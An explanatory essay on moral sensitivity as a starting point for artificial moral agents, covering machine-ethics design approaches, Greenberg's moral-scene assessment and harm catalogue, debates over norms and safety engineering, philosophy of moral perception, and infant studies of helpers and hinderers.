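# Moral sensitivity as the starting point for artificial moral agents

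## What are artificial moral agents, and what is moral sensitivity?

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts, whether or not it is conscious or responsible for its actions. Moral sensitivity is the capacity to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, such as that someone is in pain or has not understood what they are agreeing to. Noticing these features is a different task from deciding what to do about them, and people who try to build artificial moral agents have worked mostly on deciding. Some writers think a machine should first be able to detect that something can be hurt, that something is harmful and that someone is a person. Moral rules, learned moral judgments and theories of value (general accounts of what is good or bad, and for whom) would come afterwards. This proposal can be called the "sensitivity-first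 approach", although different writers defend different parts of it.

### What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics tries to put moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish it from computer ethics, which is about what people do with their machines. They argue that because hundreds of engineers may work on the parts of a complex system, and none of them can foresee how the whole will respond to a new situation, the system needs some means of assessing its own options. In one of their examples, Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast, but his credit card was refused because the company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious. He telephoned a person, who removed the flag. Allen and his co-authors then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system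 refused a relative a life-saving operation.

They set aside whether such a machine could be genuinely moral. The engineering task is to get machines to act as if they were moral agents, and a builder can work on that without settling whether machines have minds. By 2020 there was a modest body of such work. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Some were running systems, and others were only designs detailed enough to build.

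How much morality should a builder aim for? The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguished four levels:

- Ethical impact agents have effects that matter morally, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually safety, built into their design. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot of the ground and the cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out.
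- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even where principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents make such judgments too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because full agency might never be achievable and he thought merely implicit agents were not enough. Lack of consciousness did not worry him much, since a chess program plays good chess without it. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that Moor never defines an agent, so it is debatable whether an autopilot is one at all. People still use his scheme, though, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

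An explicit agent, as Moor describes it, must identify ethical information and process it. Most of his essay is about the processing. But he warns that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, and he suggests a database of those needs and the behaviour that reveals them as a substitute for empathy. This is a proposal about moral sensitivity, though he does not use the term.

Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, preferred a sliding scale to fixed levels. A simple machine in a narrow setting has what he calls operational morality, meaning that its designers foresee the situations it will meet and program the responses. A Yale Scientific article on his ideas gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can foresee that one of them might refuse to take his medication. As a machine gains autonomy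 and has to respond to more moral factors, its designers can no longer list the cases in advance, so it needs functional morality, a capacity to assess moral challenges for itself.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

There are two basic ways to give a machine such a capacity, and a third that combines them. This division goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005), and much of the later literature has kept it.

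In top-down design, the builders choose a moral theory or a set of rules in advance, and the machine applies it to each case. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the familiar example. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Over several decades, Asimov wrote stories in which these laws fail because they conflict with one another, need exceptions, and can't be applied without knowing a good deal about human motives. Moor adds that a robot that followed the first law strictly might roam the world preventing harm, or spoil its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Theories based on weighing consequences have a further problem, since the consequences of an action have no natural end and no computer can add them all up. Top-down design works better in a confined field such as medical ethics, where practitioners already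 share a short list of duties.

Bottom-up design leaves the machine to acquire moral behaviour from examples, feedback or interaction. *Taking Principles Seriously*, a paper comparing logic with machine learning as ways of aligning AI with human values, gives the example of a system trained on ordinary people's perceptions of fairness in matters such as self-driving cars. Wallach complained that learning and artificial evolution were very slow, and that nobody knows quite what goal to set for a machine that is supposed to become moral by learning. Faster computers have eased the first problem but not the second. It is also hard to predict what a trained system will do in an unfamiliar case, or to work out why it acted as it did. Allen and colleagues remark that moral upbringing is not very reliable even in humans. Moreover, a machine that learns from people's verdicts learns from what those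 people noticed, so if they all missed something, their verdicts will not reflect it.

A hybrid system starts with some moral content and learns the rest. The systems from 2005 that Allen and colleagues list include a learning model for informed consent, the rule that a patient must understand and agree to treatment. Its builders supplied prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them, and the program learned how to apply these duties. The hybrid approach avoids some of the rigidity of fixed rules and some of the unpredictability of pure learning, but both sources of error remain because people still have to choose the duties and the cases it learns from.

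All of these designs mainly cover how a machine gets from a situation to a decision, and much less how it comes to describe the situation correctly. A robot cannot follow a rule against injuring people if it cannot recognise a person. In 2007, before the current generation of AI, Wallach put "framing the challenge" first on his list of problems for top-down builders, and observed that humans were still well ahead of computers at framing problems and recognising patterns. Psychologists had by then been studying this ability in humans for about two decades.

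### Noticing as a part of moral behaviour

The American psychologist James Rest proposed in the 1980s that moral behaviour has four components. Moral sensitivity is the awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of what different responses are possible. Moral judgment is deciding which of those responses is right. Moral motivation is putting moral considerations ahead of competing wants, and moral character is having the strength and skill to carry out the decision. A person can fail at any one of these while being good at the others.

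Suppose a dentist recommends a crown. She has compared it with a filling, considered how long each will last, and reached the same conclusion most of her colleagues would. But she doesn't notice that her patient nodded through the explanation without following it, or that he will have to borrow to pay the bill. She reasoned correctly from what she had noticed, and she would have dealt with both facts properly if someone had told her about them.

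Dental schools can test moral sensitivity with the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, one of the oldest measures that Jordan (2007) reviewed in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*. Students observe a scene between a professional and a patient, take over the professional's role, and say what they would recommend and why. Raters then look for signs that the student noticed whether the patient is competent to decide, whether he understands his own health, and what he can afford relative to how well the treatment works.

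The results suggest that noticing and judging are partly separate abilities. Among first-year students, scores on the dental test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a standard test of moral judgment, so the two shared only about a quarter of their variation. Among third-year students the correlation was 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. Unreliable measurement can lower a correlation, but it does not explain the difference between the years, because the third-year students answered more consistently. Jordan also reports that moral judgment accounts for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour. Moral sensitivity could explain much of the rest, but we cannot tell how much from this figure.

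People miss a great deal in less specialised settings too. In a study of television viewers that Jordan describes, Lind and colleagues showed people a news story about a hit-and-run accident and interviewed them without prompting them to think about ethics. On average, the viewers mentioned about half of the story's general characteristics, but only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in how it was reported and 1.7 of the 6 parties the reporting could affect. Some viewers may have noticed more than they mentioned, so these figures are a lower limit on what they noticed.

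Rest's model only partly supports the sensitivity-first approach. It supports treating noticing as a separate ability, but not the claim that noticing always happens first. Rest and his colleagues held that sensitivity logically comes before judgment, but that in practice the components feed back into one another in no set order. For example, a dentist may notice her patient's confusion only when she looks at him again after deciding on a crown.

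Researchers also disagree about what counts as moral sensitivity. Rest thought that moral thinking never occurs without some feeling, and he included an emotional response in the definition. Others mean recognition alone, or recognition together with a sense that the matter is important. Jordan opens her review with a case that shows why the definition matters. In the 1970s Ford sold a small car, the Pinto, whose fuel tank ruptured when another vehicle struck the car from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at the company reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's lives had once kept him awake at night, but had become remote and dispassionate in the job. Jordan treats this as a failure to recognise a moral issue, but the man had the photographs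 in front of him. He arguably still had moral sensitivity if it means recognition alone, but had lost it if it also requires feeling or a sense of importance. Recognition alone is the natural starting point for machines, though whether it can be enough without feeling is also disputed.

### Three senses of the term

Even when "moral sensitivity" means only recognition, it covers three abilities that are easy to confuse. The example of the robot carer and the patient who refuses his medication can show how they differ.

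One ability is to notice that a moral issue is present. A robot with this ability would flag the refusal as ethically delicate and perhaps call a nurse. Butterfield and colleagues measured a similar ability in people who gather intelligence on business competitors. The subjects read a scenario and listed the issues in it, and coders recorded only whether the list included an ethical or legal issue.

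Moral sensitivity can also mean perceiving the particular features that count for or against an action. In this sense, the robot would notice that the man is frightened, that the drug made him sick yesterday and that his heart is at risk without it. The dental test largely measures whether students notice such facts about the patient. *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, a paper on how the seriousness of an issue affects Rest's four components, gives a similar description, in which sensitivity includes understanding the chain of cause and effect that leads to harm.

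A person can sense a moral issue without recognizing who is affected, or recognize that someone is affected without sensing a moral issue. Someone may feel that something is wrong with an arrangement but be unable to say who is worse off because of it. A small child may see that her brother is hurt and go to him without having any concept of a moral issue.

Moral sensitivity can also be a practised skill, like that of an experienced nurse who takes in the whole situation at a glance and already has some idea of what to do. Narvaez (2017), a psychologist who worked with Rest, describes experts in moral sensitivity as quick and accurate at "reading" a situation and at seeing what part they might play in it. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle have long described a similar trained perception as part of good character. Third-year dental students scored higher than first-years on the dental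 test, which is some evidence that training helps.

The sensitivity-first approach is mainly about perceiving particular features. A machine that detected only the presence of a moral issue could act carefully, but it would have no information about what to be careful of or for whose sake. The nurse's skill is too much to require at this stage, because it already includes much of the judgment that the approach leaves until later. An engineer can at least try to specify which features a machine should perceive, and Ariel Greenberg's work on moral-scene assessment begins there. It would have a machine identify the minds in a scene that may suffer and the things that endanger or help them.

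## Why might detecting harm and persons have to come first?

Ariel Greenberg works on behavioural modelling and on ethics for artificial agents at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In *Deciding Machines*, Greenberg (2020) works out what a machine would need to obey the opening clause of Asimov's first law, "A robot may not injure a human being". The clause is about as simple as a moral rule can be, but to follow it a robot would still have to determine what a human being is, how a human is injured, and what is injurious to a human.

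An injury, such as a burn, happens to a body or a mind. Injurious things, such as a pan of hot oil, can cause injuries. A camera system could detect every human in a kitchen and still not connect the pan with the toddler reaching for its handle. Greenberg concludes that the first step is to let machines perceive humans, injuries and injurious things, and that moral deliberation has to build on that perception.

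He leaves out the law's second half, on harm through inaction. This makes the task smaller, but a robot can't ignore all its omissions. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, a paper on healthcare robots that Greenberg co-wrote, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) give the example of a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from an incision. They argue that the robot has caused the resulting infection because it had already taken on the task. Designers must therefore specify a "sphere of responsibility" for each robot, which depends partly on the robot's abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing accidents upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling the emergency services if it can perceive that an accident has happened. A robot's duties therefore depend partly on what it can detect.

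### Moral-scene assessment in a hospital

In 2020 Greenberg complained that image-labelling software was indifferent to moral concerns. It could label parts of a picture "person", "bed" and "needle" without detecting that the person can suffer and the needle can cause suffering. He proposed moral-scene assessment as a remedy.

A delivery robot brings supplies to a hospital ward at night. A blanket covers a long, uneven shape on one bed. A training mannequin in a hospital gown lies on another, where someone left it after a class. A nurse by the window is giving a man an injection, and he winces as the needle goes in.

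The robot begins by finding the minds in the scene that may suffer. The nurse and the man clearly have minds. The shape under the blanket may be a sleeping patient or a heap of pillows. The mannequin has a face and two arms but no mind, so a detector that relies on human appearance would select it and might miss the shape under the blanket. Greenberg's three questions were about humans, but this step is about minds. The two categories don't quite match, since a guide dog has a mind and a corpse does not. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, prefer to speak of persons because people recognise one another as persons, while a machine may distinguish humans from other species without recognising personhood. They return to human biology for physical injuries, because these depend on the body's vulnerabilities.

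Next, the robot looks for whatever endangers or helps those minds. For this purpose, Greenberg is building a "harm ontology", a structured catalogue that links features of objects to human vulnerabilities. Hutler and colleagues explain that danger, in this catalogue, is a relation between an object and a particular person. For example, if the robot leaves its box on the floor, the box can't hurt the mannequin and hardly threatens the nurse, who can see it, but the man by the window could trip over it if he gets up in the dark. In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) look for the contents of such a catalogue in verbs like "puncture" and "crush".

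The robot then chooses how to interact with each entity. It can speak to the nurse, keep quiet near the blanket and treat the mannequin as equipment. Greenberg expects a machine to build its picture of the scene jointly with the people in it, so the robot could also ask the nurse what is under the blanket.

Finally, the robot reasons about possible harms, using knowledge suited to each kind of entity. The injection is a problem for this step because the needle breaks the man's skin and hurts him. A catalogue of physical harms would list both effects, yet the robot should not intervene. Greenberg says that moral-scene assessment gives a machine a "protoconscience". The prefix is fair, because by this point the robot has a record of who is on the ward and what could hurt them, but it still needs a way to decide what to do when hurting someone is for the best.

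### The priority argument

Why should all this come before moral rules or moral learning? The reasoning has five steps:

1. Every moral rule, theory or learned judgment reaches its verdicts from morally relevant features of a situation, for instance that an action would injure someone.
2. A machine can therefore apply it only to situations that it can represent as having or lacking those features.
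3. A machine that acts on its own in an unfamiliar place has nobody to enter the features for it, so it has to detect them itself.
4. Injury, and the presence of someone who can be injured, are features that every major moral theory counts.
5. So such a machine must be able to detect harm and persons before any moral rule, learned judgment or theory of value is of use to it.

The core of this argument comes from Greenberg's discussion of Asimov. The fourth step draws on Greenberg and Marble, who say that perception, knowledge representation and social cognition matter to theories based on duty, consequences and virtue, and that the need for them is "fairly uncontroversial". Their claim is about general faculties, while step 4 is about two particular features, but it is hard to think of a major moral theory that gives no weight to injuring people.

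The conclusion could mean that a machine needs detection to act morally, that engineers should build detection first, or that detection should be a separate part of the machine. The argument supports some of these claims much better than others.

The argument gives good reason to think that detection is necessary. A robot that mistakes a patient under a blanket for laundry will apply its rules about laundry instead of its rules about patients, however good those are. Step 3 allows for some exceptions. When a doctor types a case into an advisory program, the doctor has already done the detecting. Some machines also comply with a rule without applying it. A robot that is too light and slow to hurt anyone will comply with a rule against injuring human beings without having any concept of a human being. A moral theory also needs inputs other than harm and persons. People can break promises or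 jump queues without injuring anybody, and a machine that detected only harm and persons would miss that.

A working robot must detect a harm before it can apply a rule to it, but it doesn't follow that engineers must build detection first. A car needs brakes before anyone drives it, but the factory can fit them last. Greenberg and his co-authors had to accept a rule before they could say what their robot should look for. Greenberg gets his three questions by taking Asimov's clause apart. Hutler and colleagues start from the principle of nonmaleficence, the rule in medical ethics against directly causing harm, and argue that a robot can't follow it without a catalogue of harms and a means of detecting them.

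The case for starting with detection is therefore practical. Detection is easier to check than judgment. Someone can lift the blanket and see whether the robot was right, but people may still disagree about whether it should have woken the patient. Mistakes in detection also affect everything the robot does next. Greenberg and Marble add that a machine's agency is "most available to adjustment by normative considerations" at this low and early level, though they offer little argument for this. These reasons don't rule out developing detection and rules together. Engineers may have to do so, since Rest held that noticing and judging affect each other in people.

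The argument gives even less support to making detection a separate component, because it requires only that the information be somewhere in the system. A neural network trained to turn camera images directly into movements might respond correctly to people without any part that an engineer could identify as a person detector. Separation does have advantages. Hutler and colleagues want robots to be able to explain their decisions, such as why a physiotherapy robot avoided a movement that would have broken its patient's bone. This is easier if the robot keeps an explicit record of the harms it has detected. A hospital could also change the robot's rules without retraining its detectors.

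But an example in the same paper makes separation look difficult. A surgical robot has to cut its patient. The paper first calls the incision an acceptable harm, but soon afterwards says it is not a harm, although a flawed incision is. If the incision is an acceptable harm, a simple detector can flag every cut, and a later stage can clear the ones that belong to the operation. If it is not a harm, the detector needs to know about surgery and would have to make some of the judgments that the designers hoped to leave until later. The nurse's injection raises the same difficulty.

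### Below bottom-up learning

A bottom-up design typically learns from examples that pair a situation with a verdict. Suppose the delivery robot shoves the bed with the blanket out of its way, and the nurse tells it that this was wrong. If the robot had registered a person under the blanket, it could learn not to shove beds that have people in them. But if it had registered only a bed and a blanket, it might learn to avoid blankets. The nurse's verdict is the same in both cases, so what the robot learns depends on how it described the situation. The sensitivity-first approach works on that description. In this sense it is more basic than bottom-up learning and top-down rules, which both need the description.

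Such a design still involves learning, since engineers train image-recognition software on large numbers of examples. It also uses the catalogue of harms, which people write in advance. At this stage, it doesn't need training on verdicts about right and wrong. The people who compile the catalogue still have to decide what to include, and it is disputed whether they can do that without a theory of value.

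Greenberg and Marble make the bolder claim that, beyond the basic faculties, ethics for machines starts to resemble governance that people impose from outside, which makes the machines' performance brittle. That seems to go too far, because even a robot that detected a sleeping patient perfectly well would have no reason to go round the bed if it had no rule, goal or learned habit concerning patients. Hutler and colleagues, including Greenberg, do want robots to follow a principle.

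### Do norms come first?

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz start with norms instead. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements:

- a system of norms, which runs from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) to abstract values such as fairness
- a moral vocabulary, for representing norms and talking about them
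- moral cognition and affect, which include detecting violations and judging who is to blame
- moral decision-making and action
- moral communication, such as criticising other people and explaining one's own behaviour

They put the prerequisites first, though they call the order tentative. Building a network of norms, they say, "must precede the full development of other capacities". In their scheme, noticing that an event violates a norm is part of moral cognition. They give the example of a dead body in the street, which people quickly detect as a violation because their norms are so well practised.

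The injection example seems to support Malle and Scheutz. A needle going into an arm looks much the same in treatment and in assault. To tell the two apart, the robot needs to know that nurses may inject patients and that visitors may not. Malle and Scheutz stress that such norms depend on place, time, role and relationship.

Yet norms aren't enough on their own. In Malle and Scheutz's own account, a robot would use cues such as the room it is in and the roles of the people there to identify which norms apply. It also has to divide what it observes into events before it can classify any of them as violations. Malle and Scheutz discuss a sentence about a man who loses his job, walks into the personnel manager's office and shoots her. They suggest that a program should treat the verb "shot" as a strong sign of a serious violation whatever the context, and may then search for mitigating facts,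 such as that the manager was holding hostages. This is close to Greenberg's idea, since the program detects the harm first and then decides how to judge it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks for two further reasons. Malle and Scheutz say that norms must precede the *full* development of the other capacities, so a simple harm detector could still come earlier. They are also asking what would make people regard a robot as morally competent, and people might refuse to credit a robot with any morality until it showed some understanding of norms, even if its engineers had started with something else. Still, a hospital robot with a harm detector and no norms would raise the alarm at every injection, because it could not recognize that staff often have good reasons to hurt patients.

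### Is it only safety engineering?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, two critics of artificial moral agents, hold that preventing harm is ordinary safety engineering. If they are right, starting with harm gives a project no special claim to be about morality. Lift doors reopen when something blocks them, but we don't regard this as moral sensitivity. The delivery robot could likewise stop whenever its sensors detected an obstacle within half a metre. It would then avoid hitting the nurse, the mannequin and the shape under the blanket without telling them apart.

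Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who have proposed ways of teaching ethical principles to machines, answer that ethics involves more than avoiding harm. In Scientific American they wrote that if robots are to be welcome, people should perceive their actions as "fair, correct or simply kind". This is a good defence of machine ethics in general, but it raises a problem for the sensitivity-first approach because, if ethics is largely about fairness and kindness, starting with harm means starting with the part that safety engineers already handle.

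A better reply is that safety engineering depends on someone first deciding what counts as harm. One speaker in the Carnegie Council's *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?* defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them, and counts an event as harmful only if its costs are high enough "in some human sense". Engineers can decide what meets that standard in advance for a lift, but this is much harder for a robot that moves among people. Hutler and colleagues compare a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe, which is hardly a harm, with a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly shopper's walking stick, which may lead to a serious injury. A sensor that reacted only to contact with a human body would detect the first collision but not the second, more dangerous one.

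Their catalogue is also meant to cover financial, emotional and reputational harm, and harm to dignity. The delivery robot could humiliate a patient by opening his curtain at the wrong moment, even from a safe distance. Greenberg and Marble suggest that engineers tend to overlook such harms because they often replace the idea of vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which they can express as probabilities. They then lose sight of what the failure means to the person who suffers it. Someone who grows worried or insecure around a robot has already suffered some harm, even if the robot never makes a mistake.

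Hutler and colleagues give a further argument for asking more of robots than safety. Under their "Partnership Principle", people may not work with an autonomous robot unless they know or reasonably believe that it will not violate their own moral, ethical or legal obligations in doing the task. A nurse who must protect her patients' privacy can't escape that duty by sending a robot in her place. Hutler and colleagues admit that the principle is not axiomatic and may not apply where a robot can't do significant harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection may hold for a slow delivery robot with a soft bumper, but it gets weaker as robots begin to handle patients and work unsupervised, because designers can then foresee fewer of the ways someone might get hurt.

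### Why morality before other values?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin criticises training regimes that teach an AI system morality before other values. People also care about knowledge, beauty, comfort and getting things done, and it is not obvious why a machine should learn about morality first. The same criticism could apply to a machine that starts with harm and persons. The patient under the blanket may want to sleep, the man by the window may want a newspaper, and the nurse needs her supplies before the end of her shift. A robot that represented the ward mainly in terms of injury might move so cautiously that it was no use to any of them.

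The sensitivity-first approach can partly defend its priorities, because the facts it detects first are useful for much besides morality. A robot has to find people in order to deliver anything to them, for example. Builders who start with harm also don't have to rank it above everything else later. But engineers with limited time who build detectors for injury will not have built detectors for boredom, and by the approach's own argument, a machine can't give weight to something it doesn't detect.

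Hutler and colleagues partly address the difficulty by including aesthetic and cultural harms, which affect people who value particular objects. A robot would then notice more of the ways things can go wrong, but it would still have no reason to notice a newspaper that would cheer up the man by the window. Greenberg's original sequence includes such things because the machine looks for what helps the minds in a scene as well as what endangers them.

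## Do people perceive moral features before they have a moral theory?

People can notice that someone is suffering without having a list of harms. A passenger on an underground train may see that the woman next to him is uncomfortable and offer her his seat, without a general view of what is good or bad. If people ordinarily notice such things before they have a moral theory, or without ever acquiring one, then they are a working example of the order that the sensitivity-first approach recommends for machines. Philosophers have described this kind of noticing in adults, and psychologists have looked for its beginnings in babies.

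### Seeing what a situation calls for

The philosopher John McDowell holds that a good person sees what a situation calls for rather than deriving it from a code. Kindness shows why this might be true. Someone writing down its rules could start with "offer your seat to anyone who looks tired", but would soon have to add exceptions for a passenger who would take the offer as a comment on her age and for one who is getting off at the next stop. No list of exceptions would be complete, yet a kind person would recognise a new one when it came up.

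Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, notes that McDowell traces this kind of seeing to a "training of feelings", and suspects that McDowell and philosophers with a similar outlook meant "perception" as a metaphor. McDowell's view gives the sensitivity-first approach only mixed support, because his good person manages without a theory only after a long upbringing, and what she sees is already a conclusion about what to do. The experienced nurse has the same skill. An engineer would want to know whether people also perceive something simpler.

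### Two accounts of moral perception

Jonna Vance and Preston Werner distinguish two things philosophers might mean by moral perception. On the more ambitious account, moral properties themselves appear in experience. A skilled moral observer would literally see that an action is cruel, just as a tree looks like a Scots pine to a skilled forester.

Several philosophers have defended this account, including Werner in earlier work, but there is little evidence for it. Experiments support other claims about what people can see. In studies of adaptation, for example, long exposure to one thing changes how the next thing looks, which suggests that the visual system registers the property being tested. Hutton points out that nobody has found such an effect for moral properties. Werner argued instead that seeing an act as wrong is a different experience from seeing only its non-moral features, but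 he accepts that a feeling, such as horror at the act, could explain the difference.

Vance and Werner now put forward a weaker account, attentional moral perception. It holds that people's attention tends to go to the features that make actions right or wrong, and that a shift of attention can change a person's judgment. These features are usually non-moral, such as a wince. Suppose a visitor to the hospital ward twists a patient's arm. On the ambitious account, a skilled onlooker sees the cruelty. On the weaker account, she sees the twist and the wince, and her attention stays on them, but she judges the act cruel by some means other than seeing its cruelty.

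Attention of this kind would explain why one person notices a moral feature that another misses. The philosopher Lawrence Blum describes two people in an underground carriage, one of whom is distinctly aware of a woman's discomfort while the other pays her little attention. They differ only in what stands out to them. Attention also makes perception more accurate. Hutton cites experiments in which an arrow on a screen directs people either to the place where a target is about to appear or to the wrong place, and people describe the target better when the arrow is right. Because attention leaves most things out, it can also pick out the part of a busy scene that needs a moral decision before the person has applied any theory.

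This is close to what the sensitivity-first approach needs, because a machine could detect a wince without representing wrongness. But Vance and Werner deliberately don't say which features are morally relevant. They claim that human attention tends to find the relevant ones, whatever they are. An engineer deciding what to detect with a camera can't leave this open, and would need something like Greenberg's catalogue.

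### What attention leaves out

Hutton accepts that attentional moral perception exists and explains these abilities, but he denies that it can do everything philosophers wanted from moral perception.

Much of what matters morally cannot be directly observed. A remark may carry a racist meaning that listeners recognise only if they know about social relations and how usage has changed. This seems to limit eyes and cameras more than moral sensitivity, since a machine could combine what it observes with stored knowledge.

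Hutton's deeper objection is that moral facts don't follow from non-moral ones. The facts that the visitor twisted the man's arm and that the man winced don't imply that the visitor did wrong. Someone who attended perfectly to both would still need another way to become aware of the wrong. Attention therefore can't provide moral knowledge by itself, which is a serious problem for philosophers who hoped perception would supply the starting points of moral reasoning. It is less serious for the sensitivity-first approach, which relies on rules or learned judgments for its verdicts.

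Moral conversions, in which an experience leads people to give up a moral belief, are harder to explain by attention. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy thought that human progress sometimes justified executions. Then he watched one in Paris, saw the head come away from the body and heard them fall into the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. Hutton argues that attention can't explain the change, because Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, and a friend who mentioned it in an argument would not have persuaded him. Watching may have made Tolstoy give the facts their proper weight for the first time. But the facts already had a weight under his old theory, and attention alone does not explain why he stopped accepting that weight.

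A machine could have the same problem. Suppose a hospital told its delivery robot to ignore patients who shout, because most of them only want company. A better detector would register more of a shouting man's distress, but the robot would still drive past him because nothing in the detector would count against the instruction.

Hutton himself attributes conversions to emotion. Feelings can conflict with what a person believes, as when Huckleberry Finn feels too guilty to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although he sincerely thinks he ought to. Tolstoy's horror at the execution likewise gave him a reason to revise his theory. Feelings can also be wrong, as when people grow up to feel anger or disgust at harmless but unusual sexual preferences. Hutton answers that beliefs based on emotion can still be reliable if the person is alert to signs that a feeling is misplaced.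 A person's anger at an insult may disappear, for example, when she notices the speaker's wry smile.

Hutton also thinks that emotion explains why people attend to what they do. A slight initial unease keeps their attention on its object while they take in more of what matters about it. He says in a note that this first reaction presumably depends on some monitoring of the surroundings that happens before attention. If so, even on his account some crude detection comes before the emotion, though it may be no more than a response to a scream or a sudden movement. Whether a machine could do without the feelings that follow is a separate dispute.

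### Helpers and hinderers

Adults have spent years learning from other people what is right and wrong, which may be why they notice suffering. Babies have had far less of this teaching. If they can already tell good treatment from bad, the ability can't depend on a moral theory.

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported the best-known experiment on this question. Babies of 6 and 10 months watched a character try and fail to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a helper bumped the climber up the hill, and sometimes a hinderer bumped it down. The babies watched these events until they were used to them. When the experimenters then offered them the two characters, most babies at both ages reached for the helper. In further tests, babies chose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, suggesting that they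 both liked the helper and disliked the hinderer.

In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom say that the babies' responses have one crucial component of full moral judgment, because the babies were judging strangers who had done nothing to them personally. They did not claim that the responses were full moral judgments. In a later review, *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013), Hamlin makes a stronger claim, describing an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains what people later learn about morality, but admits that the research "is in its infancy".

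*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reported that conspicuous events accompanied the helping and hindering in the original videos. In particular, the climber bounced when it reached the top, so the babies may just have preferred whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by setting the bouncing against social cues. She concluded that the preference for helpers depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. Bouncing alone would not easily explain this, but it would make sense if babies need to understand what the climber wants before they can recognise help.

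### The replications

Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Their babies were 14 to 16 months old, older than those in the original study, and 16 of the 32 reached for the helper.

Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents then ran a much larger replication, using a preregistered plan and a standard procedure. They tested 1,018 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the study. Of these, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, when random choice would give 50 per cent. Excluding so many babies could hide a real preference only if they differed from those who stayed. The replication is far better evidence about the hill experiment than the original study, and it suggests that the preference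 is much weaker than the first results implied, or that the experiment doesn't reveal it.

The large failed replication doesn't rule out a preference in other scenes. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies a puppet play over a video call. A toy bear kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared together, the babies looked at the helper for about 10 seconds on average and at the hinderer for under 7, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this and other failed replications, but say that analyses pooling the results of many studies still find a robust preference. If researchers tend not to publish experiments that found no preference, the pooled figure will be too high.

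The same paper shows that the ability, even if real, would be limited. In a second experiment, one of the rabbits behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. The 48 babies looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit on one analysis, but their share of looking time, 54 per cent, was not distinguishable from chance. They showed no sign of noticing the change in behaviour. In a third experiment, where the opposite act came first, babies showed no preference.

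For *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies two looping videos side by side. In one experiment, a figure approached another in one video and avoided it in the other. In two further experiments, the videos showed helping and hindering. The babies looked longer at the friendly events, but only when the figures were interacting socially. Babies that young have had almost no chance to learn this from other people. Hamlin, who co-led the study, says in the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts* that it "could be telling us something really important about human nature". But newborns can look at something for longer without regarding it as better, and given what happened to the hill experiment, other laboratories need to repeat the result before anyone relies heavily on it.

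The claim of an innate moral core therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The experiment that made the claim famous can no longer support it, but a few positive results are hard to dismiss, and babies may tell helping from hindering in some settings.

Even if the result were secure, it would fit the sensitivity-first approach only loosely. The experimenters tested which of two actors the babies preferred, not whether the babies noticed that the climber was suffering, and a climber who fails to reach the top hasn't been injured. The babies were also responding to puppets. A detector that treated a felt rabbit as somebody with goals might well treat the mannequin on the hospital ward as a patient. And reaching for the helper is already a kind of preference, so the studies can't show that babies notice harm before they evaluate anything.

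### Harm as a template for moral judgment

Dyadic morality, a theory that psychologists developed in the 2010s, holds that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable "patient" (whoever the act is done to). For example, a reader who learns that a man deliberately "gished" a little girl, and that she cried, will think he did something wrong, although "gish" is not a word. The reader can judge the act without knowing which rule the man broke, just by recognising that he meant to do it and that it hurt her.

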